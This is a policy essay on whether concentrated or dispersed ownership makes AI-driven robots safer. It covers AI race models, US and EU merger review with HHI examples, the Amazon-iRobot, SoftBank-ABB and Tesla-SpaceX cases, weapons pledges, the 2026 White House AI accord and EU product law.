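*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the same resources are divided among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt these firms even if they stayed out, so they may as well try to win. The paper also finds that extra resources can make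 the outcome safer when there are few firms. This supports the idea that rich companies can afford more testing, but only where competition is already limited.

Reducing the market to two firms may not stop them from racing ahead of safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a game in which two firms can change their speed at any time. When neither firm is ahead, both pause as long as their technology is only slightly more advanced than safety research can handle. Beyond that point they race, and under some conditions they never stop.

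### How well the race fits robots

Robot makers compete for sales repeatedly. AgiBot's share of humanoid shipments fell by about a third in the third quarter of 2026, so its early lead did not guarantee its position. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that latecomers sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader. A company could still hurry in such a race, particularly if it expects data from its robots to keep it ahead.

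The danger of a race depends heavily on how decisive a lead is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck to the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, so that the most capable team does not always win. In their model, when luck matters enough, cutting corners is not worth the risk of an accident and the race is perfectly safe. Knowing one another's capabilities makes teams most dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Gan gets a similar result for three laboratories, where the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent if a lead counts for half as much. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's published article, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, is about states competing for a dangerous military technology, which is much closer to a single decisive contest than a market for warehouse robots is.

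Robot accidents also tend to be local. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the original race model assumes a disaster hits every firm equally, leaving each with nothing. If a robot crushes a warehouse worker's hand, its maker may have to pay compensation and may lose customers, some of them to rivals. The maker therefore has a stronger reason to be careful than a team in the race model. One firm's accident can still affect its rivals, however. After Baidu's outage in Wuhan, China froze new robotaxi licences for the whole industry.

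On the other hand, every company that sells robots can cause accidents, not just the market leader. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the losing team's carelessness contribute to a shared disaster, the total risk rose. The weaker team became more careful, but not enough to offset the smaller benefit each team got from its own precautions. This problem is smaller for robots as long as each maker pays for its own accidents.

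*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) uses assumptions closer to the robot market and suggests driverless cars as an application. Two firms each decide whether to release a product immediately or test it first. A firm that releases early gets a larger share of the market but must pay for part of any damage. It can withdraw a product that proves unsafe.

Competition can push two firms to release their products too early, especially if the products are technically similar. Being first is a bigger advantage when both products are more likely to be safe, because the first firm can then win customers who would otherwise have bought from its rival. Similar products are more likely to both be safe. By this reasoning, two robot makers that use the same supplier's model would have a stronger reason to rush and would also be more likely to fail together.

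But competition can also make firms too slow. If private tests are unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to release the product first and reveal whether it is safe, even though they would earn more in total if both released it. A merger could therefore delay a new robot's release or speed it up. Delay is not always safer, because robots can take over dangerous work. Marciniak cites research by Gihleb and co-authors that links greater use of robots to lower injury rates, particularly in manufacturing.

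### The case for several owners

Customers who can leave give a company a reason to repair faults. Suppose a repair costs $10 million and would save $4 million in compensation. A company without competitors loses money by making the repair. But if customers who bring in $10 million of profit would otherwise move to a rival, the repair saves $14 million, which is more than it costs.

Competition makes robots safer only if customers know about faults and can afford to switch suppliers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield warn that buyers may be unable to judge the safety of complex AI systems, much as airline passengers cannot check aviation software. Customers also have less reason to care about harm to other people than about harm to themselves. A shop may accept a cheap delivery robot that sometimes knocks down pedestrians, unless the law makes the shop or the maker pay for the harm.

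When several companies make robots, inspectors can compare their safety records. If one maker's robots seriously injure someone once in a million hours and another's do so once in 100,000, the second maker can't claim that its rate is unavoidable. Rivals may also be better able than universities to check a company's claims. Marciniak notes that researchers without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge results from the most advanced AI systems.

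Separate owners with separate models also keep one software error, or one person's order, from reaching every robot. That limits accidents and makes it harder for an owner to use a fleet to gain political power.

Companies can also compete without racing, at least in theory. In Gan's model, if every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about AI capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. Real companies publish late or keep some work secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model includes the risk that developers lose control of their AI, but not the risk that other people misuse published work. Publishing everything might slow a race between robot makers while giving dangerous capabilities to many more people, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

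### Aircraft and driverless cars

Boeing and Airbus have built most of the world's large passenger jets since Boeing took over its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Flying has become much safer since then, so an industry with very few suppliers can have an excellent safety record. But regulators certify every type of airliner and independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, so the record does not show that having only two large makers made flying safer.

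Boeing and Airbus also continued to race. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus began selling the more fuel-efficient A320neo. A single faulty sensor could make the MAX's software push the nose down, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The American regulator had only one domestic maker of large jets to supervise, but it had left much of the certification work to Boeing's employees.

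After the second crash, authorities grounded the MAX fleet, nearly 400 aircraft, for 20 months in the United States and longer in some countries. Airlines with Airbus jets could keep flying them, but airlines that wanted to replace their MAXs faced a wait of several years. Robot buyers could probably switch faster, because a humanoid costs far less than an airliner and needs no trained pilots, though they would still have to adapt their sites and retrain staff.

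Driverless cars resemble robots more closely, because they run on trained models and receive updates over a network. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first written report to the federal regulator left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the accident, but Waymo kept operating in the city.

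Cruise's owner, General Motors, had plenty of money for testing, but that did not guarantee a safe car or an honest report. California could stop Cruise without ending driverless taxi service in San Francisco because Waymo also operated there. An authority may find it harder to stop a company that runs all the delivery robots in its hospitals.

Neither industry offers a controlled comparison between markets with few owners and markets with many. Robotaxis may also be easier to withdraw than most robots. Cruise owned its cars and could take them off the road when it lost its permit, but a humanoid maker that has sold its robots may find them harder to recall. Thousands could keep working in private buildings after an authority bans new sales.

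### When fewer owners would help

A merger is most likely to make robots safer if the companies are direct rivals, few other competitors remain and being first is very valuable. AgiBot and Unitree, the two largest humanoid makers, are direct rivals, but if they merged, China would still have well over a hundred other makers. Mergers between American companies would do even less to slow a worldwide race, since Chinese companies make almost all humanoids.

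If Tesla and SpaceX merged, Tesla's Optimus would face the same competitors as before, because SpaceX does not sell humanoid robots. Optimus would have more money and computing power behind it. The merged company could use these resources for testing, but also to move faster.

Fewer owners would help more if an accident could harm the whole world and the company responsible could never pay for the damage. This doesn't describe today's robots well, but it might describe a future in which robots build most new robots and a lead of a few months becomes impossible to overcome. Companies would then have much stronger reasons to hurry, and the race models would be more relevant.

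For ordinary accidents, several owners are probably safer than one, provided that customers can see which robots are dangerous and can replace them. A merger does the most harm when it removes that choice and the new owner also moves all its robots to one model. Under Marciniak's test, private control most threatens people's rights when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. A single company that ran a city's hospital robots could meet all four conditions, even if its robots had fewer accidents than anyone else's.

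## What merger law and foreign-investment review can stop

A government can block a merger that would harm competition, or a foreign purchase that would threaten national security. Amazon abandoned its purchase of iRobot in 2024 after EU competition officials objected, and China prohibited part of SoftBank's purchase of ABB Robotics in November 2026. But a company that builds its own fleet needs neither kind of approval. Officials who review mergers also consider harm to customers, not whether one person should control a million robots.

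### From notification to decision

The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids purchases whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". To let officials check this in advance, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice of most deals above a set value. Whiteford's *Amid the FTC's Normal Annual HSR Act Updating* (2026) puts that value at $133.9 million for 2026, so an American robot maker buying a rival for $500 million would probably have to notify both agencies. The companies then have to wait, usually for 30 days. *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson, 2025), a memo to staff by the FTC's chairman, says the agency typically sees 35 to 50 deals a week. Most go through without further questions.

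If officials are worried, they send a "second request" for internal documents and sales data, which can add months to the review. Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) reports that the Department of Justice now sometimes asks for a smaller set of documents first and may close the case after reading them.

Officials also have to define the market, meaning the products among which customers would switch. They might imagine that one company sold every humanoid robot and raised its prices by 5 per cent. If the increase would lose money because too many customers bought ordinary robot arms instead, the arms belong in the same market. On Omdia's figures for 2025, a merger of AgiBot and Unitree would have raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration for humanoids by about 2,500 points. If the market also included the 600,000 industrial robots that factories installed that year, the merger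 would have raised the index by about 1 point.

Next, officials need a theory of harm, an explanation of how the merger would leave customers worse off. The companies can offer a remedy, such as selling one of two competing robot lines to another firm. Officials then clear the deal, accept the remedy or try to stop the merger. In the United States they normally have to persuade a judge to block it, whereas the European Commission can prohibit a merger without going to court, though the companies can appeal to the EU's courts.

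### The American thresholds

The FTC and the Department of Justice still use the merger guidelines they issued in December 2023, under President Biden. In February 2025, after the change of government, the FTC said the guidelines remained in effect, and the Department of Justice told its staff to use them "until further notice". Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) cited them as current in October 2026.

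Under these guidelines, officials presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30 per cent of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that new competitors are about to enter. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set higher thresholds of 2,500 for the HHI and 200 points for the rise.

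Suppose two robot makers with 20 and 15 per cent of a market merge, and their competitors hold 25, 20, 10 and 10 per cent. The merger raises the HHI by 2 × 20 × 15 = 600, from 1,850 to 2,450, and officials presume it illegal. They would not have done so under the 2010 guidelines, which set the threshold at 2,500.

If the company with 20 per cent instead buys an AI firm that sells no robots, the HHI does not change, because the buyer still has 20 per cent of the robot market.

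| Merger or purchase | HHI before | Rise | HHI after | Presumed illegal? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Robot makers with 20% and 15% | 1,850 | 600 | 2,450 | Yes |
| Robot maker with 20% and an AI firm outside the market | 1,850 | 0 | 1,850 | No |
| AgiBot and Unitree | 1,956–2,031 | 1,503 | 3,459–3,534 | Yes |
| Booster Robotics and Galbot | 1,956–2,031 | 53 | 2,009–2,084 | No |

The last two rows use Counterpoint's worldwide market shares for humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026. China's competition authority would probably have the most say over those mergers, under its own rules, so the American thresholds are included only for comparison.

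Judges don't have to follow the 2023 Merger Guidelines, but the agencies' approach can discourage companies from attempting a deal at all. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) notes that this deterrent effect was one of the concerns when the agencies issued the guidelines.

### How officials can object to the purchase of an AI firm

A merger may not be approved even if it does not raise the HHI. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) notes that the 2023 guidelines give more weight to vertical mergers, potential competition and series of acquisitions.

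The most obvious danger is that the buyer denies rivals an AI model they need. Suppose the AI firm earns $2,000 from each robot that uses its model, and a rival robot maker sells 10,000 such robots a year. If the new owner stops supplying the rival, it loses $20 million a year. But if 40 per cent of the rival's customers buy the owner's robots instead, at a profit of $6,000 each, it gains $24 million. At these figures, cutting off the rival is profitable whenever more than a third of its customers would switch. The owner could also weaken the rival without cutting it off, by raising the licence fee or delivering updates three months late.

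This argument is weaker if the rival can easily switch to an openly released model. Officials would have to show that such models were not good enough or that switching would take too long. The same purchase might also benefit customers. In *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny* (Gold, 2026), a former Justice Department official said that regulators tend to see vertical mergers as good for competition because they can make supply chains more efficient.

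A purchase can also remove a future competitor. If the AI firm was about to launch its own robot, customers would lose competition that current market shares do not reflect. Such a loss is hard to prove. In 2023 an American judge accepted that this theory could apply to Meta's purchase of Within, the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app, but found too little evidence that Meta would have entered that market on its own.

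Officials can also object to a series of small purchases. Suppose ten robot makers each have 2 per cent of the market, and one buys the other nine in turn. The first purchase raises the HHI by 8 points and the last by 72, so none reaches the threshold of 100. Together, the nine purchases raise it by 360 points and create a company with 20 per cent of the market. WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) lists "serial" acquisitions among the less common theories in the guidelines, along with the entrenchment of an already dominant company.

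The European Commission used a similar entrenchment theory in 2023 to block the hotel-booking company Booking from buying the flight-booking company eTraveli, because flights would have brought even more customers to Booking's hotel business. Mondaq's *Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission's new draft guidelines set out this "ecosystem" theory explicitly. By the same reasoning, the Commission might object if a dominant robot maker bought the software that most engineers use to program robots.

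When a company buys an AI firm, the natural remedy is a promise to keep supplying rivals on fair terms. Such promises need years of supervision, because a late update or a slightly worse version may be hard to detect. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* (2026) reports that Ferguson prefers companies to sell whole lines of business and dislikes settlements that need extensive monitoring. But the agencies do accept promises. Mondaq's *US M&A Activity* (2026) describes a 2026 settlement in which the FTC let 365 Retail Markets buy Cantaloupe on condition that it sold part of the business and made commitments to address the vertical concerns.

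### Amazon and iRobot

Amazon agreed in August 2022 to pay about $1.7 billion for iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Amazon made no robot vacuums, so the purchase would not have changed that market's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration. Britain's competition authority cleared the deal in June 2023.

The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation the following month and sent Amazon formal objections in November. It was concerned that Amazon could remove rival vacuums from its online shop, show them lower in search results, withhold labels such as "Works with Alexa" or charge their makers more for advertising. The Commission's preliminary view was that Amazon might profit from doing so, because the extra Roomba sales could be worth more than the lost sales of other vacuums.

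The companies abandoned the deal in January 2024, before the Commission made a final decision. The FTC had also been investigating. iRobot then announced that it would lay off about 350 people, nearly a third of its staff. In December 2025 it filed for bankruptcy, with a plan to hand the company to Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its vacuums and had become its main lender.

Colin Angle, iRobot's co-founder and former chief executive, blames the regulators for the company's collapse. Amazon could have covered iRobot's losses, but iRobot spent almost 18 months waiting for approval of Amazon's takeover and borrowed $200 million to keep going. Although the authorities had meant to preserve competition, an American pioneer of home robots ended up with a Chinese owner.

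On the other hand, iRobot was already in trouble before the Commission began its in-depth investigation. Its revenue fell by about a quarter in 2022, from $1.56 billion to $1.18 billion. Chinese competitors such as Roborock were selling advanced vacuums at lower prices, and American tariffs later raised the cost of Roombas made in Vietnam. iRobot's bankruptcy also does not show that the Commission was wrong about Amazon's shop, because Amazon might have saved iRobot and still treated iRobot's rivals unfairly.

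American merger law has an exception for companies that are about to fail. To qualify, according to Mondaq's account of the guidelines, a company must be in serious danger of failing and have little prospect of reorganising in bankruptcy. Officials also expect it to look for a buyer who would harm competition less. In 2026 the FTC pressed a failing Ohio hospital to search again after the hospital's largest local competitor offered to buy it, and the hospital found another buyer. iRobot would have had difficulty using the exception in 2023, when it could still borrow $200 million. It is also unclear whether another buyer would have paid enough to save the company.

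The case shows that an authority can stop a large company from buying a robot maker but cannot ensure that the robot maker survives on its own. The likely alternatives to a purchase, including bankruptcy, therefore matter as much as the purchase itself.

### Why safety and political power are hard to include

Competition officials can consider safety when companies compete on it. If two makers of hospital robots win customers by having fewer accidents, a merger could end that rivalry. But suppose the merged company runs all its robots on one AI model, lowers its prices and still faces several competitors. Hospitals may be satisfied, even though one faulty update could now stop twice as many robots. Officials would struggle to treat that added risk as a loss of competition. The people most at risk may also be bystanders rather than customers.

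Political power is even harder to include in a merger review. A judge normally can't block an American merger merely because the merged company's owner would have too much influence over Congress or the army. The European Commission's draft guidelines let officials consider security of supply and strategic autonomy, but only as part of the usual test of whether a merger would significantly impede competition. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes in EU Merger Overhaul* reports that the EU plans to finish these reforms by the end of 2026. Marciniak concludes that competition enforcement is necessary but not sufficient, and wants authorities to examine how chips, cloud contracts and models depend on one another instead of looking at a single market for models.

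Competition law limits political power indirectly because it can keep several companies in business. Senator John Sherman compared monopolists to kings in arguing for the first federal antitrust law in 1890. A broader legal test could let officials openly consider a company's political power, but it would also give them more freedom to reward the government's friends and punish its critics. This danger has grown in the United States because a Supreme Court decision left the FTC as dependent on the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

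A settlement can include conditions that a court probably wouldn't impose. When the media company Paramount bought Warner Bros. Discovery in 2026, 12 states sued, then settled in return for promises that included an independent editorial board of journalists for the television networks CBS and CNN (Skadden, *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda*, 2026). States could similarly ask a robot company to accept an independent board with power over updates, and the company might agree in order to avoid a trial.

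Competition law can also hinder safety. If five robot makers agreed to delay a dangerous product for six months, officials might treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict supply. Some AI companies have asked for an exemption so they can agree on limits to development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubts their sincerity. He has reason to be careful, since companies could use meetings about these limits to agree on prices.

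### Deals that may avoid review

A company can gain influence over robots without a merger that needs official approval. American law does not require passive investors to notify officials before buying up to 10 per cent of a company's voting shares. Supply partnerships usually need no notification either, so Boston Dynamics could agree to use Google DeepMind's models without asking a merger authority. Companies also need no merger approval to grow on their own, as Amazon did when it added most of its warehouse robots.

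Hire-and-licence deals, such as Amazon's with Covariant, are more controversial. Mondaq reports that the American agencies are asking for public comment on such "acquihires", which they suspect companies may structure to avoid notification. The agencies also had to return to an older, less detailed notification form in 2026 after a Texas court threw out its replacement.

Some competition authorities can review a deal even if the companies did not have to notify it. In 2024, Britain's competition authority treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection as a merger, then cleared it. The European Commission also considered it a merger but could not pursue it, because Inflection's revenue was below the European thresholds and a court had just limited the Commission's power to take cases below them. A similar deal involving a robot start-up with an excellent model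 but no sales could also escape European review.

Officials can act on minority stakes too. When the gun maker Beretta bought shares in its competitor Ruger, the FTC made Beretta agree not to put anyone with ties to it on Ruger's board, according to Skadden. But officials have to learn of a stake or partnership before they can investigate it. By then a start-up may have lost its engineers, and no authority can order them to go back.

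### China's decision on ABB Robotics

In October 2025, SoftBank agreed to buy ABB Robotics for $5.375 billion. The deal required approval from authorities including those of the EU, China and the United States, according to SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd's Robotics Business* (2025).

The European Commission cleared SoftBank's acquisition of ABB Robotics in March 2026 under its simplified procedure, which it uses for mergers that are unlikely to cause problems. Boursorama's *La Commission européenne a approuvé l'acquisition d'ABB Robotics par SoftBank* (2026) reports that the Commission found no competition concerns because the companies' combined market position was limited. SoftBank's many robotics investments are mostly in start-ups and warehouse automation.

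In early November, China's office for the security review of foreign investment prohibited the Chinese part of SoftBank's purchase of ABB's robotics business. Some headlines described this as a ban on the whole purchase, but SoftBank's statement, quoted by tv3.lt (2026), refers only to the business in China.

The business outside China is still a large part of what SoftBank wanted to buy. China accounts for about 30 per cent of ABB's robot business, and the global robotics headquarters is in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *China blocks SoftBank's US$5.4 billion takeover of engineering group ABB's robotics division* (2026). If the price were divided in proportion to sales, the remaining 70 per cent would be worth about $3.8 billion, but it might be worth less because the other factories may depend on research and parts from Shanghai.

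The reasons for the decision are known mainly from press reports. The Financial Times, cited by The Straits Times, reported that Chinese officials were worried that robot data could leave the country and help train AI models, including those of OpenAI. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors. The concern is plausible because recordings of robots at work can improve other robots and may reveal how a factory makes its products. But China was also in a diplomatic dispute with Japan over Taiwan, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

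In April 2026, China's security reviewers prohibited Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents, in a one-line statement (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Zhong Lun's *Steering the Ship* (2026), a law firm's account that doesn't name the companies, notes that the buyer had announced the deal's completion months earlier. The International Bar Association's *The Meta-Manus deal* adds that moving a company's headquarters out of China may not protect a deal if the company's technology, staff or data remain closely connected to the country.

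SoftBank and ABB still wanted to complete their deal in early December, according to *SoftBank Aktie* (2026). They could sell the Chinese business to a local buyer or list it on a stock exchange, and SoftBank would buy the rest. If that fails, ABB could list the whole robotics division or find another buyer. Boursorama's *ABB envisage une introduction en Bourse de sa robotique* reports that the talks could last into 2027 and that SoftBank might owe a break-up fee if it withdraws.

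### Does a security veto reduce concentration?

The European and Chinese authorities reached different decisions about ABB Robotics because they were protecting different things.

| | Competition authority | Security reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Protects | Customers' choice, prices and quality | Defence, technology, data and supplies |
| Covers | Domestic and foreign mergers, usually above a size threshold | Purchases by foreign investors |
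| Main evidence | Market shares, prices, internal documents | The buyer's nationality and connections, the target's data and technology |
| Court supervision | Usually extensive | Usually very limited |
| Decision on SoftBank and ABB | EU clearance | Chinese prohibition for the business in China |

A security reviewer has no particular reason to prefer many owners to few. China's veto would spread ownership if ABB listed the Chinese business separately, because two companies would then own what one owns now. But if ABB sold that business to a local robot maker, and each had 10 per cent of the Chinese market, the HHI there (a measure of market concentration) would rise by 200 points. It would not have risen if SoftBank had bought the business and owned no competitor in China.

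The veto prevents one kind of concentration by stopping SoftBank from owning the data from ABB's Chinese robots alongside its AI investments. But a Chinese company with its own AI model could still buy the business and combine it with the model, and Chinese officials might welcome this. The veto's main effect is therefore to keep the data and factories under Chinese control. China's new export controls on some walking robots, robot joints and related software, due to begin on 29 December, could give the government more say over which countries get the technology.

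A Chinese veto of a merger may still help a factory in Germany or Brazil, because it could keep robot makers in several countries and make it harder for one government to cut off everyone's supply. But the factory gains little if its own government then bans the Chinese robots. If each country had its own dominant robot company, ownership could be spread across many companies worldwide while each customer had only one to buy from.

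### The reviews facing Tesla and SpaceX

Tesla and SpaceX hardly compete, so their merger would probably change the HHI little in any market and not at all in humanoids. The Standard (2026) reports that competition experts have limited concerns for this reason, and that analysts expect Elon Musk's relationship with President Trump to help with American regulators.

Federal officials who wanted to challenge the merger would need to argue that the merged company could use SpaceX's services to disadvantage Tesla's rivals, which is called a vertical theory of harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Behind Elon Musk's plans for a mega-merger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026) reports that SpaceX rents computing power to other AI companies. The merged company could therefore give Tesla's robots priority over customers that build competing ones. Harm to competition would be hard to prove while robot makers can also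 rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Officials might have a better case if they could show that rivals depended on a SpaceX service with no close substitute, such as its satellite internet in remote places.

The American committee that reviews foreign investment would normally have no say in a merger of two American companies. But in a merger of SpaceX and Tesla, the government could ask for promises to keep the two partly separate, because SpaceX has defence contracts and Tesla does business in China.

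Texas, where both companies are incorporated, could bring its own case. Its attorney general-elect, Nathan Johnson, has promised "tremendous scrutiny" (Ehsan, 2026, *Texas' Next Attorney General Vows "Tremendous Scrutiny" of a Tesla–SpaceX Merger*). He takes office in January 2027 and had announced no investigation by mid-November. A 1983 Texas law lets the attorney general demand documents and ask a state court to block a merger that may substantially reduce competition. Johnson has said he worries that someone could have enough control over government to use public power for private gain, but in court he would have to show harm to competition. The state could delay the merger even if it eventually lost.

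Other states have recently had some success challenging a merger that federal officials allowed. After the broadcasters Nexstar and TEGNA closed their deal, several states and a satellite-television company persuaded a judge to order the two businesses to stay separate. But those companies were in the same industry, unlike Tesla and SpaceX.

The European Commission could examine whether SpaceX's technology would give Tesla an advantage that other carmakers could not copy. Officials in China and South Korea may ask the same question, according to The Standard, and a South Korean official told Reuters that the merger could need an in-depth review. Ioannis Kokkoris, a competition lawyer at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that authorities might make the merged company license important technologies to competitors. Unlike a ban on the merger, that could give other robot makers access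 to SpaceX's AI models.

China's review would probably go beyond competition. The merger would put Tesla's Shanghai factory and the Pentagon's main rocket supplier in one company. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the research institute Bruegel, told Reuters that Chinese officials would then find it harder to treat Tesla as a purely commercial business. They could delay permission to use data or expand the factory, without formally prohibiting anything. This would give China's government influence over a company that supplies the American armed forces.

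American officials can also challenge a merger years after it closes. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers this perhaps the biggest risk to the deal. He expects the companies to promise limits on their connections, doubts that the Trump administration would enforce them, and thinks a new government could undo the merger in 2029. The FTC's case against Meta suggests that this would be difficult. In 2020 the FTC sued to separate Meta from Instagram and WhatsApp, which Meta had bought in 2012 and 2014. A judge ruled against the FTC in November 2025, finding that Meta no longer had a monopoly.

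Robots would make a merger harder to undo. By 2029, one model trained on data from both companies might run every Optimus robot, with updates from a single system. A court could order the owners to sell the factories, but both companies might keep a copy of the model, and someone would have to decide which company could still update the robots already in use. The threat of a breakup case might also make the merged company more eager to please whichever party held the White House.

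## Rules and promises that bind whoever owns the robots

Merger authorities have little role when a company builds its own robots, but product laws, labour agreements and public promises can still limit how it uses them. These limits differ in whom they bind, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach and whether they survive a sale of the company. Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, but no outsider could enforce the promise, and the company withdrew it less than seven years later. A European safety law that applies from January 2027 will bind robot makers regardless of who owns them.

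### Google's promises about DeepMind and weapons

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the laboratory's technology. According to later press accounts, DeepMind's founders also obtained a promise that Google would keep it out of military use. They asked for these limits before the sale, when founders have the most bargaining power because they can still refuse to sell.

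Google did not publish the board's members, powers or decisions, so outsiders never learned whether it worked. For years DeepMind's founders negotiated for a separate legal structure that would have given them more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The board may have influenced some decisions in private, but customers and governments could not hold Google to its agreement.

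Google made a more public promise in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, such as weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Later that year it dropped out of bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles.

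In February 2025 Google removed the list of AI uses it had ruled out. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Under the revised principles, Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law, but it no longer rules out weapons. Google's founders held most of its shareholder votes in both 2018 and 2025, so a company can drop a promise even when the same people control it.

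The change matters for robots because Google now supplies models to robot makers. Boston Dynamics, which plans to use one in its Atlas humanoid, has promised not to arm its robots. Another customer might not have made that promise, and Google's published principles no longer rule out supplying a model for an armed machine.

### The robot makers' pledge of 2022

In October 2022 six robotics organisations promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree (Crowe, 2022, *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*). Videos of guns strapped to legged robots had recently spread online, and some of the robots came from these companies.

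The letter also covers software that the signatories develop for advanced robots. But they promised to review customers' plans only "when possible", and they named no outside inspector and no penalty. They also said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. They acknowledged that their promise was not enough and asked governments to prohibit misuse.

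Open Robotics, which maintains widely used robot software, signed a 2022 letter opposing the weaponization of general-purpose robots. It had spent much of the previous year discussing the subject with other companies, according to its *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022). Two months after the letter, Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought Open Robotics' commercial arm, while the non-profit foundation stayed independent. Many of Open Robotics' engineers therefore moved to a company that had not signed. Alphabet still had Google's weapons pledge at the time, but that pledge ended in 2025.

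Hyundai, whose group includes the tank maker Hyundai Rotem, already owned 80 per cent of Boston Dynamics when the letter appeared, but did not sign it. Boston Dynamics has not publicly withdrawn its promise since Hyundai's affiliates and chairman bought the remaining shares. Its terms of sale also forbid customers to use its robots as weapons, so it can refuse to service a robot that someone has armed. Such a contract is stronger than an open letter, but new managers could change the terms for future customers.

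Unitree is the clearest test of the pledge. Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot accompanying Chinese troops on an exercise, according to *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, which limits the US military's future use of its technology. Unitree has said its robots are for civilian use.

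The broadcast does not prove that Unitree broke its promise. The army could have bought the robot from a dealer and fitted the weapon itself, which would be easy with a product as cheap as Unitree's $1,600 Go2 robot dog. But no independent body was responsible for finding out. To enforce its promise, a maker would need to know who uses its robots after they are resold, and might have to disable some remotely. That would reduce the risk of misuse but give the maker more power over its customers' robots.

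### Whether the White House accord covers robots

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. *Trump's AI Accord*, in the National Law Review, describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor tests it, and an independent committee of the board receives the results.

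The accord covers robots only indirectly. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article on the partisan site The Western Journal, quotes the accord's text, in which the signatories promised to watch for dangers in "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The list does not include robots or injuries from moving machines, though "areas like" leaves room for other dangers. A frontier model that gives instructions to a robot would also fall under the general promise that models behave as intended. But many robot models are much smaller than frontier models, so a company could reasonably decide that the accord does not apply to them.

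Most robot owners did not sign the accord either. Google and Nvidia develop robot models, and SpaceX owns xAI, but Tesla, Amazon, Hyundai, SoftBank and the Chinese humanoid makers did not sign. If Tesla's Optimus used xAI's Grok, the accord's controls might apply to Grok but not to Optimus's motors, remote operators or emergency stop.

Even for the models it covers, the accord has no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Companies choose and pay their own auditors and need not publish the results. The signatories themselves mention a later law as possible, and the National Law Review considers the accord more promising as a draft for one. The president has since created a "Super Intelligence Force" that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell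 & Moring. If the 120 days run from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

### European product law

European law places duties on whoever makes, imports or sells a product, so ABB Robotics' robots would have to meet the same requirements if SoftBank completed its purchase of the business. Three laws matter most, although many of their duties do not apply yet.

| Law | Main duties for robots | Application date | Maximum fine for breaching these duties |
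|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Safe design, emergency stops, protection against tampering, records of safety software | 20 January 2027 | Each country sets its own |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of serious security problems | 11 September 2026 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design and security updates | 11 December 2027 | The same |
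| AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, records, human oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the use | For large companies, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

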